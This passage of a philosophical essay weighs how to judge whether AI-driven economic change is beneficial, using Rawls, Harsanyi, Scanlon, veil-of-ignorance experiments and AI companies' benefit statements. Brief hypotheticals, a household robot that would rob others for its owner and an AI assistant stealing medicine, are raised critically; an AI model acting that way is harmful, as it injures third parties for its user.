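Amartya Sen suggested a third possibility in "Rights and Agency" (1982), that the moral value of an outcome may depend on the evaluator's position. Similarly, Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south and not from five miles to the east, and both judgements can be objective. An outcome's value relative to an evaluator is different from its benefit to him. Suppose one of the ten owners promised his staff that they would keep their jobs, and then replaced them with software. The outcome could be worse relative to him than relative to a bystander because he broke the promise, even though it made him rich.

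Philosophers mainly use the idea to explain moral prohibitions. Many people think that Franz shouldn't commit a murder even to prevent Hans and Jens from committing one each. If there is a single ranking of outcomes, two murders are worse than one, so someone who judges acts only by their consequences would tell Franz to kill. But if a murder he commits is worse relative to him than the two he would prevent, Franz can refuse and still be pursuing the outcome that is best relative to him.

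Regan finds the comparison with Everest unconvincing. The mountain looks different from the south because different light reaches the eye. When a boy called Tommy breaks his leg, his father finds it more terrible than a neighbour does, but nothing in this case corresponds to the different light, since both are judging the same broken leg. Regan can understand the idea that the father ought to *care* more about the injury, but he thinks that is a different idea from the injury being worse.

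Evaluator-relative value would also make it harder for people to cooperate and to trust one another's advice. Suppose two fathers can each give either a benefit of 2 to his own child or a benefit of 3 to the other's child. If each has to put his own child first, both children may get 2 when both could have had 3. And if one father asked the other what to do, the other would have to recommend whatever was best relative to himself. A worker who asked an owner how to vote on AI would have the same problem.

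Schroeder questions whether anyone understands "good relative to". He invents a parallel theory on which people should do whatever is most "orange-relative-to" them. It has the same structure and prohibits the same murders, but nobody finds it attractive. He concludes that Sen's supporters are relying on the appeal of the ordinary word "good" without showing that "good relative to" has anything to do with it, though he doesn't claim to have proved that the two are unrelated.

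The idea seems more familiar than it is because "good from the worker's point of view" can mean that she believes an outcome is good, or that it improves her life. Fletcher, in *The Locative Analysis of Good For Formulated and Defended*, separates both from a third meaning, that she has reasons to favour the outcome. A worker can have strong reasons to favour an outcome that is bad for her, for instance because it cures her neighbour. Only the third meaning comes close to what Sen's supporters need, and it can be stated in terms of reasons, without appealing to a special kind of goodness.

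### Do losses to different people add up?

Even if "better overall" makes sense, there may be no way to combine what is better for each person into a single judgment. Taurek imagines having a drug that could save either one person, David, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek imagines David asking, "Worse for whom?" For David, his own death is worse. Each of the five would lose only their own life, so nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as David's. If all six were strangers, Taurek would flip a coin, and he would do the same if it were fifty against one.

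Taurek thinks people who add up losses treat human beings like valuable objects. If a fire threatens six equally precious vases, it makes sense to save five instead of one. But he thinks a person's loss matters because of what it means to that person. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, describes this as counting losses *to* people and not losses *of* people, and replies that the numbers are always relevant and sometimes decisive.

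In the 100-person society, Taurek's argument would make the owners' total gain of 8,000 irrelevant, since nobody receives 8,000. It would also make it irrelevant that 55 workers lose and only 45 owners gain, since each person's stake has to be considered separately. On the logarithmic measure, a worker loses 0.29 units of well-being if the society goes ahead, while an owner loses 1.61 if it stops, provided a forgone gain counts as a loss. Someone who refuses to add up gains and losses across people may therefore be more sympathetic to the owners than someone who does.

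Parfit replies that adding suffering across lives isn't mysterious. One person might decide that fifty headaches would be worse than a migraine, without supposing that the headaches would combine into one enormous pain. If fifty people had one headache each, there would be about as much suffering in total. Parfit also offers another explanation for why it seems wrong to let one person suffer agony so that a crowd can avoid minor pains. People may be giving priority to whoever would be worst off, while still thinking that numbers matter. Taurek claims that only a coin toss would show equal concern for everyone. Parfit answers that more people count for more because each person counts for one.

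Treating one death as exactly as bad as any number also creates a logical problem. If David's death were exactly as bad as the deaths of the five, and also exactly as bad as those five deaths plus a sixth, then the sixth death would make things no worse. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, explores two conceptions of value that might fit Taurek's view better, one of them multidimensional. If each person's good is a separate dimension, six deaths can be worse than five of those same deaths, even though David's death is not better than, worse than or exactly as bad as either group. The Pareto rule left the AI outcome and today's society unranked in much the same way.

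Taurek is more persuasive about what people may prefer than about which outcome is worse. David does nothing wrong in preferring to live. Taurek infers that David's death can't be the better outcome, because he thinks a decent person would have to prefer the better outcome. Parfit disagrees, and thinks people may prefer the worse outcome if the better one would require too great a sacrifice from them. So the worker could accept that the AI future is better overall and still oppose it, if losing a quarter of her income is too great a sacrifice.

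Taurek does allow numbers to count when people share a resource. He describes a Coast Guard captain who can rescue either a large group at the north end of a volcanic island or a small group at the south end. If nobody knew in advance where they would be during an eruption, they could all agree that the captain should save the larger group, since that would give each of them the best chance of survival. They could agree to this without deciding whose deaths were worse. But islanders who already live in the south would have good reason to refuse, and owners and workers are in a similar position because they already know which group they belong to.

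## Can an impartial point of view settle the dispute?

Owners and workers know which group they belong to, but they can still ask how the AI outcome would look to someone who had no stake in it, or who didn't know which of the hundred people they would be. Several ways of asking this give different answers about whether the AI outcome is better than today, but most lead to the conclusion that the owners should repay the workers.

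### The impartial spectator

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith wrote that people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. The spectator knows the facts and can sympathize with everyone involved, but has nothing to gain. Smith thought we need this spectator because our feelings strongly favor ourselves. A man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow wouldn't sleep tonight, but he would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet hardly anyone would let millions die to save a finger, and Smith credited this to the imagined spectator.

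Smith's spectator asks whether he can go along with what each person feels and does, rather than adding up incomes. Smith compared the pursuit of wealth to a race in which people may run as hard as they like, but the spectators turn against a runner who trips a rival. By that standard, an owner who made a better product competed fairly, but one who trained software on his workers' recorded conversations and then dismissed those workers may have treated them unfairly. Smith also thought that losing what one has is worse than missing what one only hoped for, which favours the workers.

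However, an owner and a worker can each imagine an impartial spectator who agrees with them. In the motorcycle lawsuit experiment, students had to guess what a real judge had decided, and their guesses still favoured their own side. Later theorists tried to remove the information that causes this bias.

### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi proposed such a method in two papers in 1953 and 1955. His chooser compares societies without knowing which person they will be, and assumes an equal chance of being each one. A rational person facing a risk, Harsanyi argued, picks the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate it, they multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability and add up the answers. With *n* people, each probability is 1/*n*:

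expected utility = (1/*n*) × *u*₁ + (1/*n*) × *u*₂ + … + (1/*n*) × *u*ₙ

This is the average utility of everyone in the society, so a selfish chooser who doesn't know who they will be ranks societies the same way an average utilitarian does.

For this chooser, moving from today to the AI outcome means a 55% chance of losing a quarter of their income, a 35% chance of gaining a quarter and a 10% chance of having five times as much. If utility is the logarithm of income, average utility rises by 0.08 units, about as much as an 8% raise for everyone. The chooser accepts the AI outcome despite being more likely to lose than to gain. A somewhat more cautious chooser, with an aversion of 1.25 instead of 1, would refuse. In Harsanyi's argument, dislike of inequality between people thus becomes dislike of risk to oneself.

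They may not be the same thing, though. A gambler who loses had a chance of winning, but when the society moves to the AI outcome, 55 particular people lose without ever having had a chance of receiving an owner's 1,000.

### Choosing without knowing the odds

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people agreeing on principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They don't know their class, race, sex, talents or moral convictions, or even how rich their society is and what has happened in it. Harsanyi's chooser can know everything about everyone except which person they will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls Rawls's veil "thick" and Harsanyi's "thin".

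Rawls argued that people behind the thick veil would first secure equal basic liberties, then fair equality of opportunity. Their rule for incomes, the difference principle, would allow only inequalities that make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Because liberties come first, an AI future in which ten owners could buy elections would fail however it distributed income.

On incomes alone, today ranks above the AI outcome because the workers have 40 instead of 30. But the difference principle requires comparing all the arrangements a society could adopt. If the society could share AI's net gain equally, each worker would have 121.5. Rawls would therefore keep the AI and redistribute the income until further taxes would shrink the gains enough to leave the workers worse off.

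Rawls's choosers focus on the bottom because they follow the maximin rule, choosing as if an enemy were going to assign their place. Rawls thought this was rational only under three conditions:

1. The choosers have no reliable way to estimate probabilities.
2. The choice with the best worst case guarantees something they can live with, so they care little about getting more.
3. The alternatives could leave them with something they couldn't accept.

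Harsanyi rejected the first condition. He held that a rational person treats positions as equally likely if there is no reason to think one more likely than another. Rawls replied that there seem to be "no objective grounds" for assuming an equal chance of being anybody (quoted in a Pomona College course handout). The 55% in the example is a share of people. It becomes someone's chance of losing only if we imagine a lottery that assigns people to positions, and Rawls's veil would hide the figure anyway.

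Maximin can lead to silly choices. Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), imagines someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Under maximin, they should stay, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Rawls agreed that maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. He thought the choice behind the veil was exceptional because it is final and affects everything that follows, as when people insure a house they couldn't afford to replace.

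Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi built different moral ideals into their models, and that neither made a technical mistake about probability. Harsanyi's equal chances express impersonality, in which everyone's utility goes into one sum, while Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses autonomy and reciprocity between separate people.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a position between the two, which gives extra weight to the worse off without ignoring everybody else. For instance, a chooser might treat a 45% chance of ending up above the bottom group as if it were only about 20%, and a 10% chance of being an owner as if it were 1%. On the logarithmic measure, that chooser would prefer today. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* objects that Buchak still relies on a version of Harsanyi's equal-chances assumption, which it argues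 is untenable.

The argument about probabilities may matter less than either side once thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later gave the first condition a minor role and relied on the other two. In the 100-person society, whether those two hold depends on what an income of 30 buys. If it means hunger, refusing the gamble looks sensible even to someone who knows the odds, but maximin is harder to defend if it buys a decent home and good medical care. Rawls used the maximin argument mainly for basic liberties and opportunities, and needed other arguments for the difference principle.

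Rawls also appealed to what he called the strains of commitment. People behind the veil have to choose principles they could willingly live by wherever they end up, and few workers would willingly accept a loss of 10 so that owners who already had 200 could have 1,000.

### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. His test has no veil of ignorance, so owners and workers know who they are, but each has to consider how a principle would affect the others.

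The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that complaints are compared one person at a time, so many small complaints can't together outweigh a large one. Suppose one principle lets the owners keep all their gains and another requires them to repay the workers. Each worker loses a quarter of their income under the first principle, while each owner gives up 5.5% of theirs under the second. The worker's complaint is much stronger, so the workers can reasonably reject the first principle, and the owners would struggle to reject the second.

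If the only choice were between the AI outcome and today, the answer would be less clear. Staying with today would deny an owner far more than the AI outcome would take from a worker, even on the logarithmic measure. But Scanlon doesn't have to measure complaints by gains and losses alone. A worker could object to being treated as expendable, and Parfit suggested that people have stronger claims the worse off they are.

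Considering each person's complaint separately, rather than adding complaints together, also leads to difficult cases. Politika describes one in which Jones is in pain after an accident in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many viewers miss part of the match, and many people agree. But Parfit imagined a case in which Blue and a million others will die at 30 unless we help. We can either let Blue live to 70 or let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. Blue has the largest complaint, yet giving Blue the extra years at the expense of a million people seems clearly wrong. An AI system that ruined a few people's lives and slightly lengthened millions of others would raise the same problem.

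Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, admits that his formulation has serious problems and seems to demand more of people than many of us believe morality does. He still defends the underlying idea that we should be able to justify our actions to others. He tests principles rather than single acts because people need assurance about how others will treat them. A principle that let firms replace staff without compensation would therefore burden even the professionals who kept their jobs, since they could never be sure of keeping them.

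Some related theories give each person a veto based on their own values. As Scanlon describes the philosopher Gerald Gaus's view, a principle of aid fails if even one person thinks the needy don't deserve help. An owner who despised the workers could then block any duty to help them. Scanlon asks how this respects the workers, whose needs the owner dismisses.

Harsanyi, Rawls and Scanlon would all prefer the version with repayment to the one without it, provided that repayment doesn't shrink the total by much. Repayment raises average utility, gives the worst-off people more, and removes the strongest complaint. Impartial reasoning is better here at settling how to share AI's gains than whether a society should accept AI without sharing them.

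### The child in Omelas

The theories diverge further when only a few people lose. In an 1891 essay, "The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life", William James imagined that millions could be permanently happy if "a certain lost soul on the far-off edge of things" lived in lonely torture. He thought we would immediately feel that it would be hideous to accept this bargain knowingly.

Ursula K. Le Guin took this idea from James for her 1973 story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas". Omelas is a city whose happiness depends on one neglected child locked in a basement. If anyone cleaned the child, fed it properly or comforted it, the city's happiness would end. All the citizens know this, and most come to accept it. A few walk away alone, so they no longer benefit from the child's suffering, but their leaving doesn't help the child.

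If Omelas had 100,000 people, Harsanyi's chooser would face a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the child, roughly the risk of dying on a thousand-mile drive in the United States. The chooser would accept that risk unless the child's suffering outweighed everyone else's happiness. Rawls's choosers would reject the arrangement because the city takes away the child's basic liberties, and Scanlon's test would let the child reject it too. "I took the same risk as you" is a weak justification for a citizen to give the child, especially since no lottery ever took place.

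Le Guin's story resembles the case of the Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text so that other people could have a more pleasant chatbot. But in Omelas, helping the suffering child would destroy the city's happiness. The labellers' employer could have paid them more and looked after them better without making chatbots impossible, and the owners in the 100-person society could repay the workers with about 6% of the winners' gains. Anyone who calls such harms necessary for AI should have to show that the benefits depend on them.

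### What people choose behind a veil

Harsanyi and Rawls both predicted what rational people would choose, so researchers have tried asking. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report 98 experiments with groups of students in Canada, the United States and Poland. The main design gave each group of five these options, and let them propose others:

- the highest average income;
- the highest income for the worst off;
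- the highest average above a guaranteed floor;
- the highest average with a limit on the gap between top and bottom.

The students talked for as long as they liked, usually about 25 minutes, and had to agree unanimously on a principle in a secret ballot. The experimenters then drew a set of incomes that fitted the group's principle, randomly assigned each student to one of five income classes, and paid them accordingly. In other versions, the students earned their income by correcting spelling mistakes, but they chose a principle before they knew what the task would be.

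Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about three-quarters chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average with no minimum, as Harsanyi had predicted. Only one chose the highest income for the worst off, as Rawls had predicted. All the groups with enough time to reach unanimity did so. Seven Polish groups failed, but the experimenters had made them vote after five minutes.

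In the recorded discussions, students favored a floor because they didn't want anyone to starve, but they also wanted people to have a reason to work, and many liked the idea of getting rich. They disagreed more about the level of the floor. The average at each North American university ranged from about $10,300 to $11,300 a year, slightly above what the researchers treated as the poverty level. In Poland it was about $19,700.

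Whether the students' principle favors the AI outcome depends on the level of the floor. With a floor of 30, the AI outcome passes and wins because its average income is higher. With a floor of 35, it fails unless someone raises each worker's income by 5, which would cost 275, or about 3% of the winners' gains. If nobody did, today's society would win. Two groups could therefore choose the same principle, set different floors, and disagree about the AI future.

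The participants were students with at most tens of dollars at stake. Although they didn't know their income class, they knew who they were, and one said he expected to make a lot of money later in life. Still, other studies have also found a preference for an income floor. When researchers later gave 470 Americans at two sites a similar choice, only 11% ranked maximizing the income of the worst off first. *Choosing Inequality* (Wolf and Lenger, 2013) found that participants who voted on distributive rules generally accepted stark inequality as long as they had a strong income floor.

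In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, mostly at the AI laboratory DeepMind, applied the veil to AI in five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four whose fields ranged from sparse to dense. An AI assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which helped people with dense fields, or help those who were worst off. Some participants chose the assistant's principle before they learned which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

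In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, and in the next three they were between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. The effect appeared even when participants knew that the other players were computer programs. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no significant effect. They suggest that moral reasoning may affect people's choices less when the principles aren't described in words, although participants behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than the others. A phrase such as "most disadvantaged" may also have nudged participants towards the generous answer.

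The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. This suggests that people can keep to a choice made behind the veil even after learning that it works against them. But the second round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by being generous.

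Attitudes to risk explained little of the variation in what people chose behind the veil (6.5% in the first study), while mentions of fairness explained 51%. This favours Rawls's account over the simpler explanation that people were avoiding risk, although participants gave their reasons only after choosing and may have been justifying their choice.

Participants chose to help the worst off much more often here than in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, probably because the options differed. Weidinger and colleagues didn't offer a principle that combined a guaranteed minimum with a high average, and their AI assistant gave people extra trees without taking any from others. The researchers suggest testing such mixed principles, and cases in which one participant owns the AI. All the participants in the first four studies lived in Britain, and the harvesting bonus was at most £1.50.

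Telling people the odds can also have the opposite effect. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman asked people to imagine an equal chance of being each person in a moral dilemma. This made them more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, as Harsanyi would have expected.

### Who stands behind the veil?

The chooser might be any of the hundred people in the society, but not someone abroad. Suppose the same AI also halves the incomes of some call centre workers in other countries. On the logarithmic measure, the society's total gain in well-being is 8.1 units, and each of these workers loses 0.69. If the chooser might also be one of 12 such workers, the AI outcome is worse than today by Harsanyi's method.

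Adding future people can reverse the verdict again. If AI also doubled the incomes of 100 people in the next generation, they would gain 69 units in total, which would outweigh the combined losses of all 12 foreigners and all 55 workers. Someone who looked only at the worst off would not change their verdict, because these gains don't help the people at the bottom.

Rawls designed his agreement for a single, self-contained society. Critics such as Charles Beitz replied that nobody deserves their nationality any more than their class, so the veil should hide both. Rawls disagreed, and in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he defended only a limited duty to help struggling societies. He included future generations by having the choosers pick a rate of saving they would want earlier generations to have followed. This would require some sacrifice for descendants, but it wouldn't let the owners justify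 every loss to today's workers as an investment in the future.

Animals are harder to include, because they can't agree to principles or give reasons for rejecting them. Scanlon accepts that what people owe one another isn't the whole of morality. The philosopher Mark Rowlands argues instead that Rawls's veil should hide the choosers' species from them too, since nobody earns the species they belong to.

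AI systems may eventually raise the same question. Nobody knows whether any AI system has a life that can go well or badly. If some did, copying them could quickly make them a majority. In a society of 100 people and 10,000 such systems, Harsanyi's chooser would have a 99% chance of being one of the systems, so human incomes would hardly affect the choice.

A defender of the veil can say it should cover everyone whose life can go better or worse. That principle is reasonable, but people need to argue for it before using the veil, because the choice behind the veil depends on who is included. People can still use the veil to expose special pleading. For example, someone who wants to leave out foreign workers can ask whether they would accept their reason for excluding them if they didn't know their own nationality.

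### Assumptions in an impartial description

Even if everyone agreed on whom to include, someone would still have to describe the options. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that nobody can adopt every point of view at once, and that people who try often mistake the outlook of their own, usually privileged, group for a universal one. She wanted decisions to come from discussion among people in different positions.

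The 100-person table doesn't favour any particular person, but it illustrates the worry. It records incomes but leaves out, for example, how closely software monitors the workers and whether anyone can still find a first job. Someone who had worked in a call centre might have drawn up a different table, and people choosing behind a veil can't ask for information they have never thought of.

The philosopher Charles Mills had a related objection. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), he argued that the agreements behind actual Western societies were made among white people to exclude and exploit others. Rawls's veil hides a society's history, and his principles describe a society that is already just. Mills complained that the principles therefore offer little guidance on repairing past injustice. If the owners' fortunes came partly from unpaid labour, giving the workers back their 40 might not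 be enough.

Robert Nozick, a libertarian critic of Rawls, also thought that history matters, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. If the owners had acquired their capital fairly and people had freely paid for its products, he would have said the owners were entitled to the 1,000, whatever anyone would choose behind a veil.

One answer to Young and Mills is that ignoring our own position is useful even if it isn't enough. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, an introductory text on justice, grants that the veil by itself leads us to ignore the real world too much, but adds that our own concerns can bias our thinking and that considering other points of view helps.

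Mills himself thought the veil could be repaired. In later work, he proposed that the choosers know their society has a history of racial domination but not which race they will belong to. They would want principles for redressing that domination, since they might be among its victims. Choosers considering an AI future could similarly know whose writing trained the systems and what the data workers earned, without knowing whether they would be an owner, a professional or a worker.

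## What do AI developers and researchers mean by "beneficial"?

AI companies have written the word "benefit" into their founding documents, and researchers have tried to define beneficial AI precisely enough to build it or test for it. Like people setting up a veil of ignorance, both have to decide whom to include and how to describe what happens to them. Their definitions differ on who counts, what to measure, which baseline to use and who judges the result. The companies' statements are clearest about who counts, though their wording on that is still ambiguous.

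### Humanity as a whole, or everybody in it

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California. The AI researchers and others who attended agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Under the first, researchers should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". In *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Conn (2017) asked several experts about this wording. The philosopher Patrick Lin complained that "beneficial" means different things to different people and that "it's rare that you could benefit everybody". John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, liked the word because its ambiguity means people who use it have to explain whom they mean to benefit.

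Two later principles partly explain what "beneficial" means. The fourteenth is that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", and the fifteenth is that people should broadly share the prosperity it creates. Counting beneficiaries is a crude test, since a future in which everyone gained just one unit would pass it perfectly. But the AI outcome in the 100-person society does poorly on this test, because only 45 people gain, while dividing the gains equally would have benefited all 100.

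OpenAI's founders announced in 2015 that they wanted to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". In its 2018 charter, the company instead promised to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and it kept that aim when it restructured in 2025. The two phrases can set very different standards. Humanity as a whole might benefit whenever total gains exceed total losses, as they easily do in the 100-person society. Taken literally, all of humanity benefits only if each person does. That standard is stricter than a Pareto improvement, which allows some people to gain nothing, and a technology that put a single person out of work for good would probably not meet it.

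The charter also gives no baseline. If the comparison is with a shrinking economy without AI, the AI outcome satisfies even the literal reading.

OpenAI was more specific about power, promising in its charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The charter doesn't define "unduly", but the rise in the ten owners' share of income from 29% to 66% in the AI outcome would worry anyone who thinks money buys influence. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI listed among its goals that the gains from AI be "widely shared". Widely shared gains could still leave out many people. Within days of OpenAI's statement, Dario Amodei wrote that the key challenge would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits".

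### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's legal purpose has changed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 version, which was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The purpose is now the "long-term benefit of humanity". The new wording drops the list of improvements, which didn't include economic improvement, and adds a time horizon. The time horizon makes the purpose harder to apply to the 100-person society, because the workers' losses might or might not be necessary to make life much better for their grandchildren.

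Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* divides this purpose into five aims, which it calls pillars. The first three concern safety, regulation, and democracy and global stability. The fourth is that AI brings unprecedented growth and the resulting prosperity "empowers every person to pursue a good life". The fifth is that "AI's benefits are shared by everyone", by which Anthropic means that benefits "reach people everywhere" and opportunities are "distributed".

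Neither explanation specifies an amount of benefit. A company that counted only benefits could truthfully report that they had reached a worker through cheaper goods, even if her pay had fallen faster than prices.

Anthropic president Daniela Amodei writes in her foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress on faith, and she gives examples. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. The dashboards also showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present, and the team is investigating that gap.

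These examples are decent evidence that AI is already useful in some very poor places. But they measure only how fast people write reports and what problems those people find. To show that patients benefited, Anthropic would need to know whether fewer people caught Ebola or more mothers had skilled help, and what would have happened without Claude. A few successes also can't show how the benefits are divided between countries, or between the company and everyone else, and they leave out anyone who was made worse off.

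Figures on who uses AI come closer to measuring how widely AI's benefits are shared, and Anthropic publishes some. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the 20 countries with the highest use of Claude per person accounted for 48% of traffic, adjusted for population, up from 45% in the company's previous report. Use is converging between American states, but more slowly than before, and Anthropic now expects this to take five to nine years instead of two to five. Use isn't the same as benefit, since a clerk can use AI every day in a job that pays less because of it, but a widening gap between countries is still a bad sign for the fifth pillar.

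Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* also shows how one of the fourth and fifth pillars could be met without the other. In its economic model, wages stay flat or rise if AI raises growth to no more than about twice its normal rate. In scenarios with faster growth than any in history, society becomes far wealthier, but pay and job prospects get worse for knowledge workers. This resembles the 100-person society, except that the people who lose out aren't necessarily the lowest paid. Anthropic concludes that the challenge in such scenarios is to share the gains broadly.

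Some of Anthropic's other goals would be easier to check. Through a program for health, science, education and economic opportunity, it aims to enable every child to read, write and reason, and to make surviving an illness depend on medicine "rather than geography". Literacy tests and survival rates by country would show whether there was progress on either goal, but not how much of it was due to AI.

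### Who marks the work?

Daniela Amodei writes that the report sets out how Anthropic defines success and how far it has progressed. The company is therefore judging itself by its own standard. But the report ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are responsible for holding Anthropic to its mission and have little financial stake in its performance.

The trust's power is limited. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) explains how the company planned to divide control when it listed its shares. The trust elects three of the seven directors. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but it needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Experts told Ortutay that this leaves Anthropic wide leeway to decide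 how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

Much of what Anthropic does for the public doesn't show what the company would do if the public's interest conflicted with its shareholders'. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic writes that its safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits all have for-profit value too. These activities may still do a great deal of good.

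Americans seem to want people outside AI companies to judge whether AI has caused harm. In Anthropic's Public Record survey, respondents' most popular choices for ensuring that AI benefits humanity were holding AI companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%). Liability would let injured people bring their own evidence, and a court would decide whether it proved harm.

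### Adding up preferences

Researchers have tried to define "beneficial" precisely. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposed building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and would learn about them from what people do. This uncertainty would give them a reason to ask people what they want and to let people switch them off.

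Russell wanted to avoid machines that pursue a fixed but incomplete objective. In a passage quoted by Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, he explained that a machine often sets the variables its objective leaves out to extreme values. King Midas had the same problem when he wished for gold without making an exception for his food. A machine given only the objective of raising a country's output might likewise do so regardless of who received it.

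People's preferences also conflict. Russell imagines a household robot that cares only about its owner and would cheat or rob other people for her if it could get away with it. He then imagines one that cares about everybody equally. Nobody would buy it, because it would leave its owner to make her own dinner and help people in Somalia, who need it more urgently.

For decisions that affect many people, Russell starts from a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose each person judges risky options by expected utility, and so does the machine. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one option, the machine does too. The machine must then maximize a weighted sum:

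objective = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ is the first person's utility and *w*₁ is the weight it gets. The theorem doesn't fix the weights. Even equal weights, which sound fair, require a common scale for comparing an owner's utility with a worker's.

The theorem also assumes that people agree on the probabilities, but owners and workers may not. Andrew Critch and Russell showed in 2017 that when people disagree, the weights should shift over time towards those whose predictions come true. Suppose an owner thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will create plenty of new jobs, a worker thinks there is a 20% chance, and both start with a weight of a half. If the jobs appear, the owner's weight rises to 80%, and if they don't, the worker's weight does. Both would accept this arrangement in advance because each expects to be right, but whoever is wrong would end up with less say.

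Russell would give no weight to a wish to see other people suffer. He finds envy and pride harder to deal with, because much of people's satisfaction comes from comparing themselves with others. In the 100-person society, even a weak concern for relative income can make the AI outcome worse than today, so whoever decides whether envy counts may also decide whether that outcome is judged an improvement.

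### Whose preferences?

The political theorist Heather Roff objected in Duck of Minerva that this approach inherits a familiar problem with utilitarianism, which is that someone who maximizes one thing may violate people's rights to get it. If you send an AI assistant to collect your medicine, you want it to wait in line and pay, even if stealing would be quicker. When Roff pressed AI researchers on what they meant by human values, they typically said the user's values. These may be nasty, and a machine that served them faithfully would be nasty too. Roff sees deciding whose preferences a system includes as a moral and political choice that programmers can't avoid by calling it optimization.

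A response published with the essay points out that most people's preferences already include the well-being of others, so a machine that understood its user properly wouldn't rob a pharmacy. That helps with users who care about strangers, but it doesn't help the workers if the owners don't care about them, and it doesn't settle how much weight the workers should get if the owners do. Roff's complaint about rights also applies to Russell's weighted sum, in which a large enough gain to others can outweigh any loss.

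The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, sorted out the possible targets in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people want it to do, and Gabriel lists six things it could follow:

1. a person's instructions, taken literally;
2. what the person meant by them;
3. the preferences that the person's behaviour reveals;
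4. what the person would want if informed and thinking clearly;
5. the person's interests, meaning what is good for them;
6. moral values, as an individual or a society defines them.

Suppose an owner asks an AI system to cut the cost of customer support. Under the first five, the system considers only the owner, and it may conclude that dismissing all the support workers is best for him. Only the sixth requires the system to consider the workers. Gabriel thinks people can build such a system without first discovering the true morality. Since they disagree about morality, he thinks they should look for principles that different people could accept as fair. One method he considers for this is the veil of ignorance.

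Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who worked on policy at OpenAI, used Gabriel's list in 2020 to argue that aligned AI and beneficial AI are different things. An AI system can perfectly follow its owner's instructions, intentions or wishes and still do harm, because the owner may want something harmful. O'Keefe counts a system as beneficial only if it aims to benefit many or all of those whose lives can go well or badly, so doing what is best for its owner isn't enough. A badly aligned system might also do good by accident. O'Keefe thought only alignment with moral values would make a system beneficial by definition, but that seems to depend on which moral values. An owner who shares Nozick's view of property could have a system that follows his moral values exactly and leaves the workers on 30.

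O'Keefe also proposed goals for a company that wants to spread AI's benefits. The main one is to maximize well-being, and the others include distributing benefits fairly and deferring to democratic institutions where possible. Maximizing well-being can conflict with fair distribution, even though money does more for the well-being of people who have less. On the logarithmic measure, the AI outcome improves average well-being compared with today while making most people poorer.

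### Wishes that never converge

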